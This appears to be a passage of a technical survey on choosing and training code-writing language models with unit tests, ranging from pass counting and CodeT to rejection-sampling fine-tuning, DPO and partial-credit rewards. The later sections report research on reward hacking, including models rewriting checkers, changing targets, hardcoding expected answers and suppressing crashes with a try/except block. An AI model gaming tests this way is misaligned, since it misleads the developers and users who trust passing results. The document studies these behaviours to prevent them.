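On such a small matrix, B4's answer depends heavily on the priors as well as on the test results. In their experiments, the researchers set a to 1,000 and β to between 10,000 and a million. With those values, the same formula picks C, a wrong program, by a factor of at least 58. The large β makes it very improbable that wrong programs pass unsound tests, yet C and D do so in three of four runs. The researchers chose these values for matrices with 50 or 100 programs, so the example doesn't show that they work badly there.

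### When each rule works

Chen and colleagues also used the model to work out when the simpler rules succeed. Pass counting needs many sound tests, because the chance that any wrong program matches the correct ones shrinks exponentially as the number of sound tests grows. But if the tests stay fixed and the number of wrong programs grows, pass counting eventually fails, because one of them matches the correct programs' count by chance. For example, if each wrong program has a 1% chance of matching that count, the chance that at least one does is about 10% among ten wrong programs and 95% among 300.

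Sampling more programs helps CodeT if enough of them are correct. With many samples, CodeT in effect ranks each group by its share of the programs multiplied by the number of tests it passes. As the number of programs grows, the chance that the correct group loses to a given wrong group falls toward zero if the correct group has the larger product, and rises toward one if it has the smaller. In the shared-bug example with five sound tests, the products were 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 for the correct group and 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 for the buggy one, so sampling more programs would have made CodeT more likely to choose the buggy group.

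The researchers tested the rules on problems where some sampled programs were correct and others wrong, since the choice makes no difference elsewhere. These are some of the results, with a range for B4's three settings:

| Problems and model | Random choice | Pass counting | CodeT | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, CodeGen | 32.5% | 28.6% | 51.5% | 56.8–58.0% |
| HumanEval, DeepSeek-Coder | 65.3% | 58.2% | 79.2% | 78.5–80.5% |
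| MBPP, DeepSeek-Coder | 56.5% | 71.4% | 75.2% | 75.9% |
| APPS competition problems, Codex | 7.9% | 16.8% | 17.3% | 23.1–25.2% |

Pass counting did worse than choosing a program at random in two of these rows. CodeGen, an older open model, wrote poor tests. The researchers put the share of correct tests at about 30% in simulations based on its HumanEval results.

B4's relative improvement over CodeT averaged 6.1–7.5% across all models and benchmarks, and 10.1–12.0% on problems where fewer than half the programs were correct. The largest gain was on hard APPS competition problems, where accuracy rose from 16.0% to 24.0%. DeepSeek-Coder, the best of the five models at writing HumanEval programs, showed little or no gain. On HumanEval, picking from the largest group was about as good, at 80.4%.

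### Would more exact inference help?

B4 scores only the scenario in which a whole group of programs is correct, although some programs in the group might have passed the same tests by luck. A user who wants one program should choose the one that is most likely to be correct across all scenarios. *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection* (Cai, 2026) derives a formula for that probability under B4's assumptions. The formula needs only N terms in total, so it takes little compute.

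In practice, the exact calculation almost always led to the same choice. Cai first compared the two calculations on 807 existing matrices with B4's three standard settings, and the choices matched in all 2,421 comparisons. Cai then fixed the procedure in advance and repeated it on 1,345 matrices from another project, where the choices matched in all 4,035 comparisons. Over a grid of 80 priors, the choices differed in 67 of 64,560 comparisons on the first collection and 85 of 107,600 on the second. All of these differences came from priors that favored large groups less strongly than the standard ones do.

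The changes that did occur brought no overall improvement. On the second collection, four made success on the held-out tests more likely, five made it less likely, and 76 made no difference. In one contest problem, a single program passed all 15 generated tests, and a group of 12 programs passed only one test. B4's shortcut chose the single program under one of the weaker priors, while the exact calculation chose from the group of 12. All 16 programs drawn for that problem failed the held-out tests.

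In 774 of the 1,345 matrices, no program passed the held-out tests, so no ranking method could have succeeded. Cai also found 156 matrices in which two programs passed the held-out tests but had different results on the generated ones. B4's model rules this out if both programs are correct. But each problem had at most eight held-out tests, so some of these programs may have passed despite being wrong. Better tests or a better way to write programs would probably help more than a better ranking method applied to the same matrix.

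### How many tests are enough?

For pass counting, the chance of error has an explicit upper bound. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, considered N programs, at least one of them correct, and K tests. They defined two rates:

- α is the chance that a generated test is unsound.
- δ is the chance that a generated test is sound and also fails a given wrong program. If the rate differs between wrong programs, δ is the lowest of them.

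If 20% of tests are unsound, and half of the sound ones catch the most elusive wrong program, then α is 0.2 and δ is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If δ is greater than α and the tests are independent, the chance of choosing a wrong program is at most

(N − 1) × exp(−K(δ − α)² / 2)

The bound follows from comparing a correct program with one wrong program, test by test. The correct program gains a point on the wrong one when a sound test catches the wrong one, which happens with probability at least δ. It can lose a point only on an unsound test, which happens with probability α. Its average gain per test is therefore at least δ − α. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent bounded quantities, the chance that the correct program has no lead after K tests is at most exp(−K(δ − α)² / 2). Adding up this chance over the wrong programs, of which there are at most N − 1, gives the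 bound.

With 16 programs, the bound takes these values:

| Number of tests | δ − α = 0.3 | δ − α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 | 13.8 |
| 64 | 0.84 | 10.9 |
| 200 | 0.002 | 5.5 |
| 1,200 | below 10⁻²² | 0.037 |

A bound above 1 on the chance of error gives no guarantee, because a probability can't exceed 1. With a margin of 0.3, one test per program is too few for any guarantee, while 200 tests bring the chance of error below about 0.2%. A margin one third as large requires nine times as many tests for the same guarantee.

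Pass counting can do well even when the bound doesn't apply. Xu and colleagues got most of their improvement with 16 tests for 16 programs, and using 64 tests added only about one percentage point. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that a wrong program might pass every unsound test. In the B4 simulations based on CodeGen, 70% of tests are unsound, and wrong programs pass 40% of sound tests and 10% of unsound ones. Here α is 0.7 and δ is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so the bound doesn't apply. But a correct program still scores an average of 0.18 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.11 points more per test than a wrong one, because wrong programs also fail most unsound tests.

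Independence is the more doubtful assumption. A model that writes five tests in one response probably bases them all on the same reading of the task, and separate responses may repeat the same misunderstanding. Xu and colleagues suggest replacing K with an "effective sample size" when tests depend on one another. In the standard formula from survey statistics, K tests with pairwise correlation ρ are equivalent to about K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, 200 tests are equivalent to fewer than ten independent ones, and adding more tests can't raise that number above ten, so the guarantee of 0.2% no longer holds. If the model consistently misreads the task, most tests may be wrong in the same way, and adding more makes a wrong choice more likely.

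### Scaling the number of tests

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* that using more tests helped. They drew 200 programs for each HumanEval+ problem, had another model write 100 tests, and chose the program that passed the most. Each test could contain several inputs, and a program had to get all of them right to pass. When GPT-4o wrote the tests, going from 1 test to 100 raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points for programs from Llama 3 8B and 5 points for those from Llama 3 70B. The improvement was greater on harder problems.

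More programs didn't always help. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote the tests for programs from Llama 3 70B, accuracy fell as the number of programs grew. The B4 analysis predicts this for pass counting, because each extra wrong program might score well by luck.

Ma and colleagues then trained a small test writer, CodeRM-8B, on tests that a correct solution passed and some wrong solutions failed. A single CodeRM-8B test wrongly rejected 38.6% of correct programs, and a vote of 100 tests reduced this to 22.7%. The vote accepted more wrong programs (16.5%, up from 11.2%), but overall accuracy still improved from 69.6% to 80.5%. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B wrote better individual tests, with an accuracy of 73.7%, but a vote of 100 of its tests reached only 78.3%. The researchers suggest that CodeRM-8B's tests were more varied, which would fit the point about independence, since a few tests that check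 different things can be more useful than many near-copies.

Pass counting also beat CodeT in this study. For programs from Llama 3 8B on HumanEval+, with Llama 3.1 70B writing the tests for both methods, pass counting reached 72.0%, CodeT 65.3% and a random choice 53.6%. In the B4 experiments, which used older models, CodeT had beaten pass counting. Newer models probably write more sound tests, which pass counting needs. That may explain the different results, but the two studies also set up their tests differently.

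The researchers also tried giving more tests to problems that a classifier predicted would be hard. This gained at most about half a percentage point over spreading the same number of tests evenly across problems. They borrowed the allocation formula from work on how many answers to sample, and they note that it may not suit tests.

A model that writes tests can also become less useful as the models that write the programs improve. Xu and colleagues used CodeRM-8B's tests to rank programs from a newer model with 7 billion parameters. On LiveCodeBench, the tests raised accuracy to 41.7%, from 37.0% when programs were chosen at random. On TACO, another collection of contest problems, they lowered it slightly, from 24.1% to 23.7%.

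### Adding a learned scorer for software agents

Ranking is harder when the task is to fix a bug in a large project. The system is then usually an agent, a model that reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps. Each attempt ends in a patch. Jain, Singh and colleagues (*R2E-Gym*, 2025) drew 26 attempts per issue on SWE-bench Verified from an agent with 32 billion parameters and compared two ways of ranking the attempts.

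The first way used tests. A second agent looked through the project and wrote new tests meant to reproduce the bug. The system also ran the project's existing tests and discarded patches that broke more of them than others did. The second way used a learned scorer, which works like the reward model in the previous section but reads a log of the agent's reasoning and actions as well as the patch.

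| Method | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 34.4% |
| 26 attempts, ranked by tests | 43.7% |
| 26 attempts, ranked by the scorer | 42.8% |
| 26 attempts, ranked by both | 51.0% |
| At least one of the 26 correct | 64.4% |

Current agents solve far more issues, but the comparison is still informative because each method alone stopped improving at about 43% and the combination scored well above that.

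For most issues, fewer than 20% of the generated tests distinguished the best-ranked correct patches from the best-ranked wrong ones, so many patches tied. Some tests didn't reproduce the bug, and others failed even the correct fix. On a small share of issues, up to 10% of the tests passed a wrong patch and failed a correct one.

The scorer gives each attempt a number between 0 and 1, so it rarely produces ties, but it relies partly on what the agent wrote about its own work in its log. Without the log, the scorer's result fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. In one wrong fix for SymPy, the scorer's attention was highest on the agent's statements that the fix worked and handled edge cases. Attention is only a rough guide to what drives a model's prediction, but the drop in accuracy supports the same conclusion.

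The combined method keeps only the attempts with the highest scores from the learned scorer, then adds each one's score to the number of generated tests it passes. Test counts are whole numbers, so the scorer mostly breaks ties. For example, an attempt that passes 8 tests with a score of 0.9 gets 8.9, which beats one that passes 8 with a score of 0.3 but loses to one that passes 9 with a score of 0.2. Skipping the first step and ranking all 26 attempts this way lowered the result from 51.0% to 49.8%, probably because harmful tests could then raise the rank of more wrong attempts. Using only the project's existing tests with the scorer gave 47.4%, so the generated tests added 3.6 points despite their faults.

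The scorer added far more here than the single point that Orlanski and colleagues found on contest problems, probably because the generated tests leave many more ties.

Writing more tests can also be a better use of computation than making more attempts. Going from 16 attempts to 21 raised R2E-Gym's result from 47.6% to 48.4%, while running the test-writing agent five more times, which usually takes less computation, raised it to 49.3%.

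Later work improved the scorer. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer with 30 billion parameters and used it to choose among 32 attempts per issue on the same benchmark, without running any tests. This raised the success rate of Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0% and that of the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%.

Such a scorer needs a lot of training data. Scorers trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts sometimes chose worse patches as the number of candidates grew, because a single wrong patch with a mistakenly high score can be chosen over a correct one. Results improved up to about 25,000 examples and then leveled off. The scorer also still depends on tests, because Shum and colleagues ran them to label each training attempt as a success or a failure, so it can learn the tests' mistakes.

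## Training on the programs that pass

Filtering and ranking choose among programs that a model has already written, and they leave the model itself unchanged. A developer can also train the model on the programs that passed, so that later programs pass more often. The usual name for this is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, or RAFT. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, describe a loop that looks like this for code:

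1. Sample several programs for each task from the current model.
2. Run the tests and discard every program that fails.
3. Adjust the model's parameters to raise the total log-probability of the programs that remain.
4. Go back to step 1 with the updated model.

Some versions restart from the original model in each round. *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, fine-tunes the base model on all the successful runs collected so far, because repeatedly fine-tuning an already trained model can make it drift. After these rounds, it switches to reinforcement learning.

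### Filtering as a reward of 1 or 0

Reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward J. The direction in which a small change to the parameters raises J fastest is the policy gradient:

∇J = E[r(y) ∇log π(y)]

Here y is a program drawn from the model, π(y) is its probability, r(y) is its reward, and E is the average over draws. If r is 1 for programs that pass and 0 for the rest, the failed programs add nothing to the average. This leaves the gradient of the log-probability of the kept programs, which step 3 above follows. One fine-tuning step on fresh samples is therefore a policy-gradient step with a reward of 1 or 0, apart from a constant factor.

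Most reinforcement learning methods also subtract a baseline, such as the group's average reward. Suppose the model writes eight programs for a task. These are the weights that each method gives them:

| Method | Passing program (2 of 8 pass) | Failing program (2 of 8 pass) | Every program, if all 8 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on passes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward 1 or 0, minus the average | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
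| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Reward 1 or −1, no baseline | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Failed programs have a weight of 0 in fine-tuning, but they still become less likely because probabilities sum to 1 and the passing programs take a larger share. The update treats a program that failed the tests the same as one the model never wrote. Subtracting a fixed baseline makes individual updates less noisy without changing the average update, since ∇log π(y) averages to zero over the model's own samples.

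The developer also chooses whether to give equal weight to each passing program or to each task. If 12 of 16 programs pass on an easy task and 1 of 16 on a hard one, training on every passing program gives the easy task twelve times as many examples. Averaging within each task first gives both tasks equal weight. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that weighting programs equally raises the average chance of passing, p, while weighting tasks equally approximately raises the average of log p. This is because the gradient of log p is ∇p / p, which equals the average of ∇log π(y) over successful samples. Hard tasks matter more on a log scale, where going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 50% to 100%. A task with no passing programs contributes nothing, so the approximation improves with more samples per task.

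### Why the loop has to repeat

The match with reinforcement learning weakens after the first step, because the samples then come from an older version of the model. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that when successes are rare, fine-tuning on filtered data maximizes a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. The bound can be derived from the inequality x ≥ 1 + log x, where x is the factor by which training has raised a passing program's probability since sampling. The program contributes x to the true objective but, in effect, only 1 + log x to the fine-tuning objective. The two are equal at x = 1, but if the program has become ten times as likely, it contributes 10 to the first and about 3.3 to the second. The bound becomes looser as the model moves further from the one that wrote the samples. *Tapered Off-Policy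 REINFORCE* (2025) makes the related point that training without failed examples keeps the model close to the samples, which limits progress until someone draws new ones.

Correcting for old samples can help a lot. Xiong and colleagues weighted each token by how much its probability had changed since sampling and capped the effect of large changes. They tested this on mathematics, where a checker compares final answers, rather than on code. These are average accuracies on three benchmarks:

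| Method | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| The same, corrected for old samples | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reward 1 or −1, no baseline | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

With the correction, training on correct answers alone came within a percentage point of GRPO. It improved faster at first but slowed after about 100 rounds, and GRPO overtook it. The researchers link the slowdown to a rapid fall in entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are. With low entropy, the model keeps writing similar answers and has little chance of finding a better one.

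Using failures carelessly can be worse than ignoring them. With rewards of 1 and −1 and no baseline, training on a problem where every answer is wrong makes all those answers less likely without showing the model what to write instead. Dropping such problems, which GRPO already ignores, improved this method substantially, while dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards added little.

Failed answers can still contain useful steps. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned one copy of a model on 19,000 correct solutions to math problems and another on 19,000 incorrect solutions to the same problems. The second copy scored only 5–10% lower, apparently because many of the incorrect solutions contained sound steps. A hard filter discards those steps and keeps any bad steps in solutions that happen to succeed.

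### Preference training

Preference training uses a failed program as an example of what to avoid. The most common method, direct preference optimization or DPO, takes a passing program y⁺ and a failing program y⁻ for the same task and minimizes

−log σ(c × [log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻))])

where π₀ is the model before training, c is a positive constant, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With c = 1, doubling the passing program's probability and halving the failing one's lowers the loss to 0.22. But halving the passing program's probability and cutting the failing one's to an eighth gives exactly the same loss. DPO therefore pushes the two programs apart without guaranteeing that the passing one becomes more likely, whereas fine-tuning on passes pushes directly for that.

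A task with 4 passing programs and 12 failing ones can form 48 pairs, while a task where every program passes or every program fails can form none. A related method called KTO needs only a good or bad label on each program, so it can use unpaired programs. The difference may not matter much in practice. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), the pass rates of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DPO and with KTO differed by at most about 1.2 percentage points on all seven measures.

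*Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that DPO needs only the order of the two programs, not their exact rewards. That makes tests a convenient source of pairs, but faulty tests produce unreliable pairs. *DSTC* (2024) built pairs from a model's own programs and tests. When the researchers checked these pairs with tests from a much larger model, both programs passed or both failed in 36.9% of them.

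Using failures didn't always improve results either. In the mathematics experiments by Xiong and colleagues, the Qwen model scored 48.8% after repeated rounds of DPO, lower than it did after plain fine-tuning on correct answers.

### The filter as a limit of reinforcement learning

If a developer could fine-tune a model on unlimited passing programs and the model could imitate them perfectly, its output distribution would be the original model's distribution conditioned on passing. Failing programs would have probability zero, and a passing program that was twice as likely as another before training would still be twice as likely afterwards.

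Reinforcement learning leads to a softer version of this distribution if it includes a cost for moving away from the original model π₀. The usual cost is the KL divergence, the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over programs drawn from the new model. With a weight β on the cost, training maximizes

E[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the best possible distribution multiplies the probability of every passing program by e^(1/β) and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. (To check this, call that distribution π* and the rescaling constant Z. The objective then equals β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*), which is highest when π = π*.) If the original model passed with probability p, the new one passes with probability

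p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

so the odds of passing rise by a factor of e^(1/β):

| β | New chance of passing, from 10% | New chance of passing, from one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.0003% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.0007% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | 99.8% |

As β falls toward zero, the chance of passing approaches 100% for any task that the original model could solve at all, and the distribution approaches the filtered one. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) prove this limit in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*. A hard filter and a binary reward with a small KL penalty therefore have almost the same target model.

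The two methods can still produce different models, because real training only approximates the target. Suppose 90% of the passing programs for a task use a loop and 10% use recursion. A model that writes only the loop version gets the full reward, and its divergence from the filtered distribution, measured over its own programs, is just 0.11. Fine-tuning on filtered samples measures the divergence in the other direction, over the passing programs, so a model that can never write the recursive version has an infinite loss. Fine-tuning thus favors covering every kind of solution, though it may leave some probability on wrong ones, while reinforcement learning favors correct programs and may drop the rarer solutions.

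Kruszewski and colleagues saw this trade-off when they trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. The model trained using GRPO with no KL penalty was more accurate than the original model on a single attempt, but the original overtook it at around 16 attempts. On one problem, the GRPO model wrote 16 identical proofs. Training with an objective closer to the fine-tuning objective gave the highest chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. The researchers did not test code generation.

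Xiong and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since variety fell faster when they trained only on successes. This is likely because they drew only four new samples per problem in each round, from the updated model. If two kinds of solution are equally common and four samples pass, there is a one-in-eight chance that all four are of the same kind. Training then makes that kind more common in the next round's samples, and nothing corrects the imbalance. Perfect filtering would not have this problem, because filtering an already filtered distribution changes nothing.

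The ideal filter is also only as accurate as its tests. In the earlier resampling example, 69% of the passing programs were correct, so a model that imitated them perfectly would pass the tests every time but be wrong 31% of the time.

### ACE: filtering with inputs meant to crash programs

Better tests let fewer wrong programs into the training set, but their expected outputs are hard to produce. In *ACE*, Huang, Yu and Wei (2026) tried adding test inputs with no expected output. A program passes such a test if it finishes normally within the time and memory limits, whatever it prints.

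One model both writes the programs and generates the adversarial inputs, using a separate small set of trainable weights for each role. The researchers trained it on about 4,500 contest problems from a collection called CodeContests. Each round works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 programs and 16 adversarial inputs per problem.
2. The system runs every program on those inputs and on the problem's ordinary tests, which do have expected outputs. It discards inputs that break the problem's rules or crash all 16 programs, since those are probably invalid.
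3. It drops programs that pass less than 80% of the ordinary tests or less than 30% of the adversarial ones.
4. It scores the rest as 0.6 × the ordinary pass rate + 0.4 × the adversarial pass rate, and keeps at most the top 12.5%, or two programs out of 16.
5. It fine-tunes the program writer on those programs. It trains the input writer with KTO, labeling an input good if it crashes some programs and bad if it crashes none.

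Suppose three programs get these results:

| | Ordinary tests passed | Adversarial tests passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program P | 100% | 4 of 16 | dropped |
| Program Q | 80% | 16 of 16 | 0.88 |
| Program R | 100% | 10 of 16 | 0.85 |

Program Q ranks first although it gives wrong answers on a fifth of the ordinary tests. The filter thus rejects programs that fall below its thresholds and ranks the rest by score, and it can rank a program with known wrong answers above one with no known wrong answers.

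After five rounds, ACE had improved both models that the researchers tried. These are the chances that a single program was correct, alongside results for ReasonFlux-Coder, a rival trained with generated tests that include expected outputs:

| Model size and benchmark | Before ACE | ReasonFlux-Coder | After ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, CodeContests | 41.7% | 24.0% | 46.7% |
| 4B, MBPP | 25.6% | 33.3% | 35.8% |
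| 4B, LiveCodeBench | 32.4% | 33.2% | 37.5% |
| 7B, CodeContests | 23.2% | 26.4% | 29.3% |
| 7B, MBPP | 24.1% | 29.5% | 28.8% |
| 7B, LiveCodeBench | 30.4% | 33.5% | 38.9% |

The 4B model scored 34.8% on CodeContests with the full method, and each of three separate changes to the method lowered that score. It fell to 30.7% when the trained input writer was replaced with one that produced random variations, to 24.9% when the input writer was left untrained, and to 22.9% when the program writer was trained with KTO instead of fine-tuning.

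These ablations offer only weak evidence about which parts of ACE matter. The paper's main results give 46.7% for what appears to be the same model, trained on the same data for the same five rounds, and even the untrained model scored 41.7% there. Huang and colleagues don't explain why these results differ from the ablations. An untrained adversary also did worse than random variations, which is odd.

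Huang and colleagues stress that ACE needs no reference code and no separate reward model. It still relies on ordinary tests with trusted expected outputs, and without them a program that printed nothing and exited would get a perfect score. The researchers themselves warn about a subtler version of this, in which a program merely suppresses its errors:

```python
try:
    print(solve(data))
except Exception:
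    print(0)
```

This program doesn't crash on any adversarial input that would have raised an ordinary error in `solve`, but the 0 it outputs instead may be the wrong answer. Training on such programs would teach the model to hide crashes. The paper mentions this risk but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

### A few cheating examples among thousands

A filter based on unit tests also keeps programs that pass by tampering with the tests. These programs can make up a larger share of the training data than of the original samples, because the filter removes the programs that fail. If 10% of samples solve a task, 2% pass by tampering with the tests and the rest fail, then one in six of the programs that pass tampers with the tests.

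*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied how such examples affect a model. In each task, the model must combine a few given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It receives one file for its solution and another with the code that checks it, and it may edit both. It can therefore pass by rewriting the checker to accept anything, or by changing the target. The researchers could detect this exactly by checking the arithmetic against the original problem.

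Researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. In about 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, o4-mini had cheated without being told to, sometimes after failing to find a real solution. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on this data and then trained them with GRPO, rewarding them for passing the editable check and for correct formatting.

Without the fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Fine-tuned models still almost never cheated at first, but several quickly learned to during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to cheat without the fine-tuning, now cheated on 96.3% of problems when it always chose its most likely next token, and on 85.0% with random sampling. It also got worse at solving the problems honestly. Llama 3.1 8B remained honest, and two smaller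 models cheated less than 20% of the time.

The fine-tuning data seems to have influenced the method of cheating too. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the checker, as o4-mini had done in some of the fine-tuning examples. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target instead. In one case it couldn't reach 57, so it set the target to 175, a number it had reached.

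To test whether the share of cheats mattered, the researchers built sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Higher shares generally led to earlier cheating. With 5%, Llama 3.2 3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time, though it had stayed below 20% after training on the full dataset. The 5% set contained 100 cheats and the full dataset nearly 200, so the share probably matters more than the count for models of this size.

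Hardcoding also spread to ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues showed the models up to three tests per HumanEval problem and used an AI judge to look for programs that hardcoded the answers. Among programs from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that passed the visible tests, the share flagged as cheating rose from 3% before any training to 38% after reinforcement learning. On harder LeetCode problems, the share reached 14%. These figures are less certain than those for the arithmetic task because the judge agreed only moderately to substantially with human reviewers.

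Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning worked best. After the same reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of problems honestly, the highest rate of any method tested. Penalties during reinforcement learning also kept cheating below 20%. The cheating examples were easy to remove because a computer can check arithmetic exactly, but most software has no such check. A developer could compare files before and after to catch edits to the tests, or make the tests read-only, but neither would stop a program from hardcoding expected answers. The experiments covered only small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, and cheating done openly in a single response.

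Cleaning the demonstrations may not be the only remedy. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used Countdown-Code with demonstrations, 10% of which were cheats, and added a reward from a second model that learned to tell the demonstrations from the trained model's outputs. Cheating rose briefly around step 30, then fell back to nearly zero. The researchers suspect that once cheating became common, the second model began to associate it with the trained model's outputs and rewarded it less.

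### When every training example is honest

Even a perfect filter on final programs may leave something harmful in the training data. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) tested this with GPT-4o-mini on coding problems that came with several tests, one of them wrong. A filter that required every test to pass would have kept only programs that special-cased the wrong answer, so the researchers filtered for honesty instead:

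1. They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. It did so 28% of the time.
2. They drew ten responses per problem and selected honest ones, using an AI judge to detect special-casing. They then inspected the data by hand and removed two or three cheats that the judge had missed, which left 146 examples.
3. They deleted the instruction to special-case from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the honest responses.

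The resulting model special-cased significantly *more* often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the instruction in the training prompts, special-casing fell, as one would expect from training on honest programs.

The responses included the model's written reasoning and its code, and fine-tuning trains the model to imitate every token of both. In half of the reasoning texts the model mentioned the tests, in 32% it said it intended to pass them, and in 20% it noted that a test was wrong. In one, it considered adding a special case for the wrong test before writing the correct function. With the instruction deleted, fine-tuning probably taught the model to think about passing the tests without being told to, and on new problems that thinking sometimes led it to cheat.

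The effect depended on how much a model cheated to begin with. The same 146 examples increased special-casing in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high rates. In every model, though, deleting the instruction led to more special-casing than keeping it.

The researchers don't think this explains why leading models cheat on tests, and they confirmed the effect only on these problems and a multiple-choice version of them. They also didn't train on the code without the reasoning, which would have been the most direct test of their explanation. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* wrote that the filter makes training differ from evaluation, because it removes cheating responses only from the training data. Another suggested that the filter favors problems where cheating is unnatural, so the model may learn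 to talk about cheating from cases where it had little reason to cheat.

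## All-or-nothing and partial-credit rewards

Fine-tuning on passing programs and reinforcement learning with the usual binary reward both ignore how close a failed program came to passing. The alternative is to give partial credit for passing some of the tests. This gives the model more to learn from, but it can also reward programs that will never be right.

### Scoring a partly correct program

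Suppose a task has 20 tests, 18 easy and 2 hard. Program E passes every easy test and neither hard one. Program H passes both hard tests but only 14 of the easy ones. Let K be the number of tests, and let sₖ be 1 if a program passes test k and 0 if it fails. Three common rewards score the two programs like this:

| Reward | Formula | Program E | Program H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 if every sₖ is 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
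| Pass rate | Σ sₖ / K | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Difficulty-weighted | Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ | 0.50 | 0.89 |

In the last row, each hard test has nine times the weight w of an easy one, which is enough to put H ahead of E.

When Xiaomi trained the 7-billion-parameter model in *MiMo* (2025), it sorted each task's tests into difficulty levels by how often programs from several models passed them. It assigned points to each level, like the subtasks in the International Olympiad in Informatics, and used two versions of the reward. The soft version splits a level's points equally among its tests, which amounts to the weighted formula above. The strict version awards a level's points only if a program passes all the tests in that level and in every easier one. If the two levels are worth half a point each, E still gets 0.50 under the strict version, but H gets nothing.

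The reward can also depend on the order of the tests. *RefineRL* (2026) counts only the tests that a program passes before its first failure, divides by the total number of tests and squares the result. A program that fails only the third of ten tests gets (2/10)², or 0.04, although its pass rate is 90%.

A staged reward also gives credit for what happens before any test passes. An early example is CodeRL, a 2022 system by Hung Le and colleagues. It gave −1 to a program that didn't compile, −0.6 to one that crashed, −0.3 to one that ran but failed a test, and 1 to one that passed everything. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, use a finer scale:

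| What the program does | Score |
|---|---|
| Has a syntax error | 0 |
| Has valid syntax | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints something | 0.6 |
| Passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4 × k/T |

These stages are based on how programs failed on a set of contest problems. About 60% of the failed programs printed a wrong answer. About 25% printed nothing, often because they computed a result but never printed it, and a binary reward scores that mistake the same as a syntax error.

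However, the scale gives too much credit to programs that do nothing useful. A model whose programs print a random word on every task averages 0.6, more than the 0.5 averaged by a model that solves half its tasks and makes a syntax error on the rest.

The experiment is too small to settle whether the stages help. Sijwali and Saha trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters and tested it on 20 problems. The best version wrote valid syntax on 60%, up from 45% before reinforcement learning, and passed at least one test on only one problem. Two other versions fell to 15% and 25% valid syntax. No version used a binary reward for comparison. The reported average rewards also don't fit the scale. The full reward was 0.6 times the score above plus 0.4 times a security score, and every program got the full security score. With 45% valid syntax, the average before reinforcement learning should have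 been at least 0.45, but the paper reports 0.40.

### Groups that give no update

One argument for partial credit is that binary rewards often provide no training signal on hard tasks. If each program has a 1% chance of passing every test, a group of 16 contains no full pass 85% of the time. Every reward in the group is then 0, so GRPO makes no update. Easy tasks have the same problem when all 16 programs pass. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, trained Qwen3-8B with a binary reward and found that typically 60–70% of groups gave no update.

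One remedy, which Xiaomi used for MiMo, is to drop these groups and sample other tasks until the batch is full, so that every group in it contributes to training. This requires extra sampling. In Xiaomi's measurements, a simple implementation made each training step 2.45 times as long, although running the sampling and the tests in parallel removed most of the difference. Xiaomi also tried permanently removing solved tasks from the training data, but this made training unstable, so it moved them to a separate pool and drew from that pool 10% of the time.

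Dropping groups with zero advantage may help even without refilling the batch. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reports steadier progress on a mathematics benchmark when these groups were left out.

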